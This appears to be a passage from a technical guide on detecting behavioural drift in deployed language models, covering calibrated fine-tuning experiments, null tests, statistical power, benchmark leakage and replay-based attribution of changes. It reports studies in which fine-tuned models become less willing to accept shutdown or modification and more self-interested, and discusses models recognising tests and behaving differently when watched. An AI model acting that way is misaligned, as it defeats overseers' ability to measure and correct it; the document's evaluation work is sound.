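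Scheduled assessments are still necessary because monitors miss some changes. When an assessment finds a difference, an hourly monitor that detected the same change can date it to within about a day, which makes it easier to match to a changelog entry or an edit to the system prompt.

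## Calibrating the test with known amounts of drift

If an assessment finds no difference, the system may be unchanged, or the test may be too coarse to detect the change. One way to find out is to try the test on deliberately changed systems. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did this by training two open-weight models on harmful medical advice.

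### Questions, models and doses

Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether a model would take more access or resources than its task needs. Another 30 asked whether it would let its operator stop or modify it. Each question had six wordings. The test also included 35 harmful requests, each with one wording, from a public benchmark called HarmBench. A language-model judge sorted the answers into categories. An answer counted as aligned only if the model declined the extra resources, accepted the stop or refused the request. Hedged answers counted as not aligned.

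Kaplan fine-tuned two models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which cannot. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small dataset, in this case 6,000 medical questions with answers. The share of subtly harmful answers varied between versions, from none to all, and the other answers were correct. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same.

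The main comparisons use the version trained only on correct answers as the reference, because fine-tuning has effects of its own. With reasoning off, Qwen refused 31 percentage points fewer harmful requests after training on correct advice alone. Using the original model as the reference would have made this drop look like an effect of the harmful data.

Kaplan had first tried a broader test of seven behaviours. Training on harmful advice lowered the overall share of aligned answers by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the share fell by about 18 points for self-interest and 16 for accepting oversight. Kaplan then wrote new questions for these two behaviours, because the largest of several noisy results tends to be an overestimate. On the new questions, the share of aligned answers for self-interest fell by 12 points.

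Testers can set the share of harmful answers in the training data, but they cannot know in advance how much it will change behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effects of such training depend heavily on minor properties of the data, such as the length of the answers. The same share of harmful answers in another dataset could therefore shift behaviour by a different amount.

### The null test

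Each version answered every question twice, giving two independent samples. Kaplan (2026), *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, explains why the true difference between two such samples is zero even with a biased judge. Both come from the same response distribution, so they are interchangeable and neither can score higher on average.

Kaplan ran this null test on 40 combinations of model version and settings. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. The interval excluded zero in one case for oversight and in none for harmful requests.

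A null test can also reveal programming errors in the testing software. The earlier study included a speed-up that, in theory, leaves the response distribution unchanged, so any measured difference would suggest a programming error. Kaplan found two errors this way during development.

Passing a null test does not show that the judge is accurate. Kaplan argues that a judge's errors cancel as long as they are the same before and after a change. This is true of a constant offset, but other errors shrink the measured change. Suppose the judge labels a share s of harmful answers as harmful, and a share f of harmless ones. If the true rate of harmful answers is r, the recorded rate is

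f + (s − f)r

so a true change of Δ appears as (s − f)Δ. On medical answers whose quality was known in advance, Kaplan's judge caught 77% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged none. If it did equally well on the models' own answers, a recorded rise from 0 to 54% would correspond to a true rise of about 70 points.

### The minimum detectable change

A two-sided test at the 5% level flags a change when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To be detected 80% of the time, the true change must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, which makes the minimum detectable change 2.8 standard errors. Detecting a change 90% of the time requires the true change to be 16% larger.

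The table gives the minimum detectable change in percentage points for some of Kaplan's comparisons.

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% harmful data against 0% | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% against 0% | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 0% against the original model | 6.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
| Llama, 0% against the original model | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

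Much of the variation comes from how predictable the answers are. On self-interest, Qwen gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time with reasoning on and 85% with it off, while Llama gave it about 63% of the time. An answer with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so random error is about 2.2 times as large at 63% as at 95%. But a 95% rate can rise by only 5 points, which leaves little room to detect an improvement. The harmful requests gave the least precise results because there were only 35 of them, with one wording each.

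The standard error falls with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. Kaplan's 30 questions could detect a change of 8 points in Qwen with reasoning off. Detecting 4 points would take about 120 questions, and 2 points about 480. Adding wordings of the same questions helps much less than adding new questions, because answers to different wordings of one question are correlated. This correlation multiplied the variance of Kaplan's comparisons by up to three.

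A better judge would barely improve the test's precision. When the current judge scored the same 600 answers twice, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Its noise accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variance in the self-interest comparisons, so removing it would reduce their standard error by at most 8%. Most of the remaining noise came from randomness in the models' answers.

Detecting changes in rare behaviours takes far more data. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version. Yet Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that most studies of harmful fine-tuning still use the method from the first paper on the subject, which has only eight questions. They warn that the resulting rates depend on those questions, the judge and the thresholds. In their own tests of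 eight models, similar overall rates could come from very different kinds of misbehaviour.

### What a finding of "no change" leaves possible

An equivalence bound is a limit on how large a change could be present when a test has detected none. It is the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the tester makes two claims, each with a 5% error rate, that the change is not below the range and that it is not above it.

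| Self-interest comparison | Measured change | 90% interval | Equivalence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% against 0% | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.9 | ±2.9 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% against 0% | −4.7 | −9.2 to +0.3 | ±9.2 |
| Llama, 0% against the original model | −2.2 | −8.6 to +4.2 | ±8.6 |

None of these changes is statistically significant. But if an operator can tolerate a change of 5 points, only the first result shows that the system is within that limit. Testers can use the minimum detectable change to plan an assessment and the equivalence bound to report which changes its results rule out.

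These bounds don't account for differences between servers. Results for the original Qwen varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, and the first comparison in the table involves different instances. This is another reason to take the two samples of a null test on different days.

How the judge handles unclear answers can also affect the measured difference. In one comparison of the original Qwen on two server instances, the aligned rate differed by 2.8 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero. When Kaplan set aside answers that took no position, often because the model had misunderstood the question, the difference shrank to 0.3 points. Such answers should have their own category.

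### Drift that reasoning hides

Qwen's results depended heavily on whether it reasoned before answering. The table shows the percentage-point change in its aligned rate on self-interest and the share of its answers to new medical questions that were harmful.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
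| Self-interest, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

At 75% harmful data, the model moved by about 1 point with reasoning on, well within the noise, and by 30 points with reasoning off. The weights were the same in both cases. A second judge, which graded answers from 1 to 7, also found no change with reasoning on.

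The 30-point figure is the highest of three measurements. Two later experiments with the same fine-tuned model and reasoning off gave 20.9 and 22.9 points. All three are far above the result with reasoning on, but they differ enough that the size of the hidden change is uncertain.

A short stretch of reasoning was enough to hide most of the drift. When Kaplan allowed up to 256 tokens of reasoning, the change at 75% harmful data fell from 20.9 points to 4.7. With up to 4,096 tokens it was 4.4 points, which was still detectable. The main experiments may have missed this remaining drift because the program discarded and retried any attempt in which Qwen used up its 8,000 tokens without answering, and the longest reasoning seemed to come with more drift. As with the retry rule in Shao and colleagues' questionnaires, retrying can remove the answers that would reveal a change.

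The model did not seem to be concealing bad intentions. At 75% harmful data, misaligned reasoning led to an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 cases. One possible explanation is that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training more influence over the answer.

A tester should run the probes with every reasoning setting that users may encounter, and also with reasoning off where the API allows it, because results at one setting reveal little about the others. Operators often shorten reasoning to save money, and defaults change between models, as they did from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. The tester should also count answers that ran out of tokens. The original Qwen almost never ran out, but after training on correct advice alone it did so at least once on 30% of the probes. This count doesn't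 require a judge, but it shows only that the model has changed, not how.

The format of a question can also hide drift. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of ordinary conversations and computer code with security flaws. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned on the standard questions. When the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the training data, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. Probes should therefore include the formats that the system handles in use.

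Kaplan is the study's only author and tested two small open models, mostly with one training run for each share of harmful data. Kaplan caused the drift by fine-tuning the models and did not test any provider's updates. It is unknown whether reasoning hides drift as completely in larger models.

### When the system recognises the test

Fixed questions can also miss drift if a system recognises the test and behaves differently with users. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 models read transcripts and judged whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. Their AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing scores 0.5. The newest model from each of the three closed developers did best. Because the models were asked to make this judgement, the results don't show whether they would recognise a test unprompted or behave differently if they did.

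Counting how often a model mentions being tested is not a reliable substitute. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite UK AI Security Institute results for two successive Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

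The main danger for drift testing is that one version of a system may recognise tests more often than another. Suppose a system refuses 60% of certain requests from users but 90% when it recognises a test. If the share of tests it recognised rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, the measured refusal rate would rise from about 64% to 74%, although users would see no change. The same effect could hide a real fall in refusals.

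The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Donnelly and colleagues cite studies in which models that mentioned being tested often behaved more safely, and another in which adding or removing such mentions had little effect on the answers. Kaplan's judges gave the probes an average of 6 out of 7 for resembling tests, but answers to the most test-like self-interest questions drifted no more or less than answers to the others. This is only weak reassurance, because nearly all the questions may have been recognisable as tests.

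A test built from real conversations is harder to recognise as a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a chosen user message and had a new model write the next reply. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The rate for the replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

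However, fresh samples of traffic bring back the input shift that fixed probes remove. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's time in service than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. An operator can avoid input shift by storing one sample of conversations and replaying it at every assessment, but the sample will become less representative as users' habits change, and it may contain private information.

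Outsiders have to use public conversations, which are less representative. Predictions of ChatGPT's misbehaviour rates were off by an average factor of 2.44 when they used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and by an average factor of 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT traffic.

More realistic test environments can help too. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes an environment that models were less likely to classify as a test than they were to classify Petri, an open-source auditing tool, as one. Results from a new environment aren't directly comparable with earlier results, so the tester should run both environments side by side at least once.

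### When the questions have leaked

If a model's training data include the test questions, a higher score may reflect memory rather than a general change in behaviour. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked four base models for this on 20 public benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a new question, then let it keep writing after it answered. They counted a test question as leaked if the model reproduced it exactly, together with its reference answer, when neither was in the prompt.

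ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% and 0%. When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first place to last, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. The lower scores may understate the models' ability, because a model might have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them.

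Leaks can also appear between versions of one model. The researchers checked whether two Kimi models stated rules that appear only in the hidden grading tests of a benchmark for agents. According to an automatic judge, Kimi K3 stated such rules on 1 of 63 tasks and the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro on 9. Someone comparing versions with a repeated test could mistake the benefit of such knowledge for a general improvement.

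Keeping the questions private prevents the most direct leaks. But *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that a private question may still rely on published material or follow a familiar template. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) says that removing the exact questions from the training data is not enough, because paraphrases and discussions of them may remain. Private questions also make it harder for others to check the results, and a tester who uses an API still has to send them to the provider.

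Newly written questions are harder to memorise. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) generates them automatically and finds fewer signs of memorisation than in existing benchmarks. For drift testing, however, replacing all the questions loses the precision gained by reusing probes.

Rotating only some of the questions is a compromise. If a tester replaces 50 of 200 questions each quarter, consecutive assessments share 150, and the standard error of the change is about 15% higher than if they shared all 200. But after four quarters none of the original questions is left. The tester can then compare with the first assessment only by adding up the quarterly changes, each of which has its own error.

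A private reserve of questions can help to check whether the regular test questions have leaked. The tester asks the current version the reserve questions once, stores the answers, and asks the questions again only if accuracy on the regular set improves unexpectedly. If accuracy has risen by 15 points on the regular questions and by 2 on the reserve, the regular questions have probably leaked. Each use sends the reserve questions to the provider, so the tester can rely on them only a few times.

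## What repeated tests of deployed models have found

Researchers have repeated tests on the same snapshot, the same alias and successive named versions of a model. Users expect some change from a new named version, and studies of successive versions mainly show the size and direction of that change. All the studies below used meaningful questions, unlike the hourly monitoring of endpoints.

### The same snapshot on two dates

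In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put twenty moral dilemmas to ten models and collected 1.35 million answers. Each dilemma offers a choice between breaking a moral rule for a greater benefit and keeping to the rule. Huang varied the wording of the questions and the order of the options, which separates a model's preference between the two courses of action from habits such as favouring whichever option comes first.

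Let p₊ be the probability that a model chooses a course when it is printed first, and p₋ the probability when it is printed second. The model's stance z and the effect of order b are then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1  and  b = p₊ − p₋

A model that chooses the course 70% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second has a stance of 0.2 and an order effect of 0.2. If the figures became 65% and 55%, the order effect would halve and the stance would stay the same. Average entropy would rise only from 0.941 to 0.963 bits, so a test that recorded entropy alone would probably miss the change.

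Huang sent thousands of prompts, unchanged, to three models a second time to check how repeatable the answers were, using the same model names and with reasoning off.

| Model | Time between tests | Pairs of answers | Same answer | Change in stance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 weeks | 2,981 | 97.5% | −0.007 (−0.019 to +0.005) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 weeks | 5,440 | 98.8% | −0.002 (−0.008 to +0.003) |
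| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 to 14 days | 5,251 | 85.6% | +0.001 (−0.024 to +0.026) |

Luna gave a different answer to about one prompt in seven when retested, but this looks like baseline variation. Agreement was 85.7% for prompts repeated after about 14 days and 82.5% for the 126 prompts repeated after about three days, whereas drift would normally make agreement fall as the interval grows.

These percentages exclude every pair in which the program could not extract a choice from one or both answers (19% of pairs for Haiku and Luna, 26% for Sonnet), so they would not show a change in refusals. Huang compared refusals separately. In both rounds of testing, Sonnet 4.5 refused all of more than 6,000 requests about two veterinary dilemmas, and Luna refused none of more than 50,000 requests. This rules out a large change, but a small one would hardly show in such clear-cut cases.

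Luna's stable average also masked changes on individual questions. A measure of contradictory answers changed by 0.167 between rounds on one dilemma, even though its wording was identical. The same measure had differed by 0.182 between two wordings of another set of questions. Huang did not attribute that difference to the wording, because the measure had changed almost as much on the dilemma that had not been reworded.

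Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed more. Over seven weeks, its tendency to favour the option printed first shifted by −0.091 on a scale from −1 to 1. Reasoning was off and Huang used the same client software on both dates, so neither can explain the shift. If Anthropic kept this snapshot fixed, as it says it does, the shift came from chance or from the software around the model, as in the company's 2025 service faults.

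It is hard to rule out chance as the cause of the shift. The repeatability figures in the table are at most 0.007, about a thirteenth of the shift, but they come from other models and measure stance, in which order effects cancel. A proper baseline would repeat the same order measure on Sonnet 4.6 several times within a few days. Huang also used 11 matched groups of questions to compare answers that differed in both date and client software. The total difference was −0.057. Subtracting the −0.091 for time leaves +0.034, with a 95% interval from −0.028 to +0.153. Huang cautions that this remainder combines the effect of the text the client adds to each prompt with the effect of the few days that still separated the two sets of answers.

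Sonnet 4.6 was least stable in how much it reasoned when it could choose the amount itself. Huang tested its maximum reasoning setting about two weeks after the other settings, so comparisons between them partly reflect the date. Running the settings side by side would avoid this problem.

Drift on this scale is small compared with the effect of rewording. In one series of questions, Luna favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, even after Huang balanced the order and labels of the options. The figure fell to 0.13 when Huang reworded the whole question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose". If Huang had used the two wordings on different dates, the difference would have looked like drift more than three times as large as Sonnet 4.6's.

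### The same alias on two dates

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found a much larger change behind OpenAI's alias gpt-5-chat-latest. They studied whether chatbots encourage delusions and conspiracy theories. In 20-turn conversations, another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user easily drawn into such ideas. Graders looked for four harmful behaviours, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and four helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. They rated each instance from 1 to 3, and the score is the average total of these ratings per turn.

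The researchers compared existing August 2025 results from SpiralBench, a benchmark by co-author Sam Paech, with tests they ran in early October, using the 14 opening messages common to both sets. A GPT-5 judge scored harmful behaviour roughly ten times as high as helpful behaviour in August. In October it scored helpful behaviour higher, by what the researchers call the same order of magnitude. Human graders, who scored only the October conversations, gave 5.05 for helpful behaviour and 1.95 for harmful behaviour, a ratio of 2.6.

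The reversal is probably real. The scores for a second alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, were about the same in August and October, and a change in the judge or the simulated user would probably have affected both aliases. But the size of the reversal is uncertain because the test used only one conversation per opening message. The human graders' harmful score for October had a standard error of 0.65. If the August conversations varied as much, the difference between the months would have a standard error of about 0.92, and the minimum detectable change would be about 2.6. That is more than the harmful score in October, so a test of this size can detect a reversal but could easily miss a moderate change.

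The design may also magnify a change in the assistant, because only the opening message was fixed and Kimi K2 wrote each later message in reply to the assistant. An assistant that agrees with a delusion early on is likely to receive more delusional messages, which give it more opportunities to agree. A tester could separate this feedback from the change in the assistant by giving both versions the same stored conversations and comparing only their next replies.

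An announced update may explain the reversal. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October to better recognise and support people in distress. OpenAI reports that the update reduced undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. Its documentation describes gpt-5-chat-latest as pointing to the GPT-5 snapshot used in ChatGPT, so the alias should have received the update. The timing is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it, because "early October" could include tests from before the update.

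OpenAI also published a comparison of the 15 August and 3 October versions on disallowed content. Scores, where higher is better, rose from 0.785 to 0.910 for sexually exploitative content and from 0.653 to 0.706 for harassment and threats, but fell from 0.933 to 0.925 for extremism. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its models had handled badly, so the scores do not measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. The tests cover different behaviour from the delusion study, but they confirm that the two versions behaved differently.

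An alias tested through the API may behave differently from the product that uses the same model. Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants paste the simulated user's messages into the ChatGPT website. For GPT-4o, human graders gave a harmful score of 7.40 on the website and 12.70 through the API, a difference of about 2.7 standard errors. For GPT-5, the scores were 2.26 and 1.95, a difference well within chance. A test of the API does not cover the website's own system prompt, filters and tools, and OpenAI had said it might pass sensitive conversations on the website to a different model.

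### Successive named versions

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) started much of the debate about drift. The paper compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task, including mathematics, sensitive questions, opinion surveys, programming and medical licensing questions. In the best-known result, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, while GPT-3.5's improved greatly.

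As Kaplan notes, Chen and colleagues also measured how often the same version gave a different answer when asked again, and reported rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Two runs cannot differ in accuracy by more than the share of answers that changed. If those rates also apply to the prime-number questions, chance could explain at most 7 of the 33 points, so the change in GPT-4's behaviour is larger than baseline variation.

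Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, argued that GPT-4's habitual answer had reversed while its ability had not changed. They were responding to the first version of the study, which asked only about prime numbers. If a model that cannot recognise primes calls 97% of numbers prime in March and 3% in June, its accuracy on such a test would fall from about 97% to about 3%, even though it is no less capable.

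| Numbers in the test | Accuracy in March | Accuracy in June |
|---|---|---|
| Primes only | 97% | 3% |
| Composites only | 3% | 97% |
| Equal numbers of each | 50% | 50% |

The model seems to have lost nearly all its ability when tested only on primes, but seems to have gained that ability when tested only on composites. The entropy of the pooled answers would have shown no change, because it was 0.194 bits in both months. The Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.806 bits would have revealed the reversal.

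The figures of 84% and 51% come from a later version of the study that also includes composite numbers. On an equal mix of primes and composites, a model that ignores the number scores 50% however often it says "prime". The March version scored 84%, so it could distinguish many of the numbers. The June version's 51% is what a model would score by habitually giving the same answer. The objection was right about a test that used only primes, but a switch from one habitual answer to the other cannot explain the whole fall from 84% to 51%.

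That fall does not necessarily mean GPT-4 had lost the underlying ability. Chen and colleagues attribute part of it to the June version less often following instructions to reason step by step. A prompt that reliably produced this reasoning might have recovered some of the accuracy. Either way, developers whose programs used the old prompt got worse results.

Entropy could have made the decline look like an improvement. On a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, a model that is right 84% of the time and makes both kinds of error equally often answers "prime" half the time, so its pooled answers have an entropy of 1 bit. If it later answers "composite" every time, the entropy falls to zero. Calculating entropy separately for each number would avoid this problem.

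Newer versions have also improved. In the delusion study, the harmful score on the ChatGPT website fell from 7.40 for GPT-4o to 2.26 for GPT-5, a difference of about 3.7 standard errors. The helpful score rose from 2.39 to 3.22, less than one standard error, so Kirgis and colleagues found good evidence of less harmful behaviour but little evidence of more helpful behaviour.

Average scores also hid a difference in when the two models suggested outside help. Over all 20 turns, the averages were close, at 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for GPT-5. But GPT-4o's suggestions peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5 made more of them as the conversation went on. A user who becomes more distressed over a long conversation would notice this difference. Tests for drift in conversations should therefore compare early turns with late ones.

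### A broader audit of open models

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, asked whether a trust score measured on one version of a model still holds for the next. They tested three successive generations from each of four open-weight release lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). All the models had at most 12 billion parameters and ran quantised to 4 bits. The researchers gave each model a fixed set of 200 questions from each of five benchmarks on truthfulness, social bias and safety, using three prompt templates.

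On average, a benchmark score changed by 8.00 percentage points, up or down, from one generation to the next. The table shows this change for each release line, calculated from its published scores. The net change takes direction into account.

| Release line | Average size of change | Average net change | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 8.6 | +7.3 | +15.5 |
| Qwen | 11.3 | −3.2 | −26.6 |
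| Mistral | 3.7 | +1.2 | +6.5 |
| Gemma | 8.3 | +4.0 | +34.7 |
| All four | 8.0 | +2.3 | +34.7 |

Scores fell in 19 of the 40 comparisons, so newer generations were not reliably better. The net change was only 2.3 points because rises and falls partly cancelled out.

For comparison, the researchers simulated scores with each line's true accuracy held constant and every answer drawn independently. The average change in the simulations was 2.22 points, and only one simulation in a thousand exceeded 3.30. The observed change was 3.6 times the simulated average.

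The three templates asked the same 200 questions, so their results were not independent and this simulation does not measure baseline variation in the usual sense. If all three had always agreed, the simulated average would have been √3 times as large, or about 3.8 points. The overall figure of 8.00 would still be more than twice that, but Mistral's 3.7 would be no larger than expected by chance. But reusing the questions makes comparisons between generations more precise. Fan and colleagues acknowledge both effects and present the ratio as a description, not as a significance test.

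The models always chose the most probable token, so an unchanged model should answer the same questions almost identically each time. Even Mistral's changes on these 200 questions are therefore probably real. The larger margin matters for conclusions about other questions on the same topics. A null test that ran one model twice would have shown how much of the variation came from the computation alone.

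Real changes in the answers may not always reflect changes in truthfulness or bias. The program cut off each answer at 64 tokens and took the first or last option letter as the model's choice. A newer model that gave longer explanations could therefore score lower without being any less truthful. This could have contributed to Qwen's fall from 51.3% to 24.7% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that test whether models repeat common misconceptions. Reading the answers would show whether it did, but Fan and colleagues did not keep the individual results.

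Four of the five tests also differed from the benchmarks' standard forms, and some generations differed in size as well as training. Gemma's 34.7-point rise, for example, came with an increase from 9 to 12 billion parameters. The audit supports the researchers' advice to remeasure trust scores after each major release, but the 8-point average is not a forecast for larger models or for updates behind an API.

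### Political answers over 36 weeks

Most of these studies compared only two dates or a few versions. *Changing Tunes*, a 2026 study of political drift, followed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. It used 200 questions on 12 political topics, based on real changes in regulation. The models generally stayed neutral, but their answers shifted slightly to the right, and the size of the shift varied by topic and model. The shifts often coincided with the release of new versions. The models also hedged more over time.

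Many of the shifts coincided with releases, so new versions are a more likely cause than random variation, which would not be expected to cluster around those dates. But comparing each week with the next for 12 topics and three providers gives 1,260 comparisons, and about 63 of these would be false alarms at the 5% level if nothing had changed. A gradual trend over many weeks is therefore better evidence of change than any single weekly jump.

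A political shift in a model's answers may reflect new facts or different sources rather than a new bias. When a government changes a regulation, an accurate answer about its effects may change too, and a system with web search will retrieve different news each week. Including some questions about settled historical policies would help separate changes in the system from changes in the facts.

Entropy would be a poor measure of the increase in hedging. If a system's share of hedged answers rose steadily from 10% to 90%, and all its other answers took the same position, entropy would rise until half the answers were hedged and then fall back to its starting value.

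### Repeats and entropy in the published data

None of these studies reports Shannon entropy among its main results. They use accuracy, average ratings, agreement between answers or positions on a political scale. In some cases the data would not allow entropy to be calculated, because the delusion study has only one conversation for each opening message on each date, and the trust audit has one answer for each question and template.

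Huang asked many of the questions up to eight times and released every answer with its date, so other researchers could calculate entropy for each question and compare it over time. The agreement rates allow a rough estimate of entropy. If every question had two possible answers with the same split, Luna's 85.6% agreement would correspond to a split of about 92/8 and an entropy of 0.4 bits, and Sonnet 4.5's 98.8% to an entropy of about 0.05 bits. Luna was much less consistent than Sonnet, even though neither model's average stance had measurably changed.

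Most of the inconsistency in Huang's data came from differences in how the questions were worded. When models rated the two courses of action on a numerical scale, differences between equivalent wordings accounted for about 90% of the variation in the typical configuration, and repeats of the same wording for about 10%. The share due to repeats ranged from 0.7% to 27.9%. Entropy calculated from repeats of a single wording would therefore have missed most of the inconsistency, although it could still be used to detect a change in the answers to that wording.

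It is also unclear how much drift these studies could have missed. Kaplan points out that neither Chen and colleagues nor Kirgis and colleagues state the smallest change their tests could detect. A 2026 study by Naser, which traced changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models, does not state this either. Huang does not treat failure to detect a difference as evidence that two results are equivalent.

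## Telling apart updates, prompt changes and data shifts

Once a test has confirmed that refusals have risen, the operator can look for the cause by changing one part of the system, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the rise persists. Huang did this by retesting Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same client software and reasoning setting. Testers can plan for such comparisons by sending the same probes into the system at more than one point.

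### Where a change appears

Suppose a pharmacy runs an assistant on a provider's model. The tester sends the fixed probes to the model through the provider's API, with no system prompt, documents or tools, and also sends them through the whole application, as a customer would. Meanwhile, the pharmacy records how often the assistant refuses customers' own questions. As a control, the tester sends the probes to an open-weight model on the pharmacy's own computer, where the weights, software and settings never change. All the answers go through the same test code and judge.

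| Cause | Probes to the bare model | Probes through the application | Customers' questions | Local control model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model or serving software | Move | Move | Move | Level |
| New system prompt, documents or tools | Level | Move | Move | Level |
| Different mix of questions | Level | Level | Move | Level |
| New judge or test code | Move | Move | Move | Move |

Because the local control model stays the same, a change in its results beyond baseline variation must come from the test. If recorded refusals rise from 20% to 31% for the assistant and from 12% to 19% for the control, up to 7 of the assistant's 11 points may come from the test. Rescoring stored answers checks the judge more directly, but unlike the control, it cannot reveal a fault in collecting the answers, such as a new client library that cuts them short.

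Subtracting the control's 7 points from the assistant's 11 would be risky, though, because it assumes that the change in the judge affected both sets of answers equally. A judge that has started to count polite warnings as refusals will shift a politer model's score more. The control is therefore better for flagging a problem than for correcting the result.

These patterns can also mislead the operator. An updated model might answer the bare probes as before but follow a long system prompt more literally. Only the answers to probes sent through the application would then change, and the operator would wrongly look for the cause in the application. To check for this, the tester can store the complete text the model received for some probes in March, including the system prompt and the retrieved passages, and send the same text with the same settings in June. If the answers to the stored text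 have changed, the cause is on the provider's side. If only the application's answers have changed, the cause is in the software that builds the request or handles the reply.

### Dividing a change by replay

Fixed probes can show that both the system and the inputs have changed, but they cannot show how much each change contributed to a rise in live refusals. To measure that, the tester needs replay, which means running stored inputs through another version or configuration of the system. Suppose the pharmacy's system refused 10% of customers' questions in March and 22% in June. The pharmacy has a random sample of questions from each month and can still use March's system, so it runs both samples through the March and June systems.

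| | March's questions | June's questions |
|---|---|---|
| March's system | 10% | 15% |
| June's system | 16% | 22% |

Changing the system first adds 6 points, and changing the questions afterwards adds another 6. In the opposite order, the questions add 5 points and the system adds 7. Averaging over both orders gives

system: ½[(16 − 10) + (22 − 15)] = 6.5 points

inputs: ½[(15 − 10) + (22 − 16)] = 5.5 points

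Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues set out the general method in *Why did the distribution change?* (2021). They replace the old parts of a process with the new ones one at a time, record how much each replacement changes the result, and average over every possible order. Each part's average is its Shapley value, a measure from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among the players. These shares add up to the whole change, and a share is negative if one change partly offset another. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) applies the method to changes in a model's performance and proves that an unchanged factor gets a share of zero.

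Budhathoki and colleagues use existing data and a diagram of which variables cause which to estimate the combinations that never occurred. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (Zhou, Janzing and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach in simulations of online sales. The approach failed when the diagram was wrong, and about 30 observations were too few even when the diagram was right. Replay needs neither the diagram nor the estimate, because the pharmacy can run June's questions through March's system.

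### When the causes interact

The new system alone would have added 6 points to the original 10% refusal rate, and the new questions alone would have added 5, for a total of 21%. The remaining point is an interaction, because refusals rose most on the kind of question that had become more common. In this example, questions about drug doses grew from 10% to 20% of the total, and the new system refused 70% of them instead of 55%. It refused 10% of other questions instead of 5%. Averaging splits the extra point equally between the two causes.

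An interaction can also account for the entire change. Suppose a new safety classifier blocks questions about a drug released in May. The rate is 10% for March's questions on either system and for June's questions on March's system, but 22% for June's questions on June's system. Averaging assigns 6 points to each cause, although neither alone would have changed the rate. A tester should therefore report all four rates as well as the shares.

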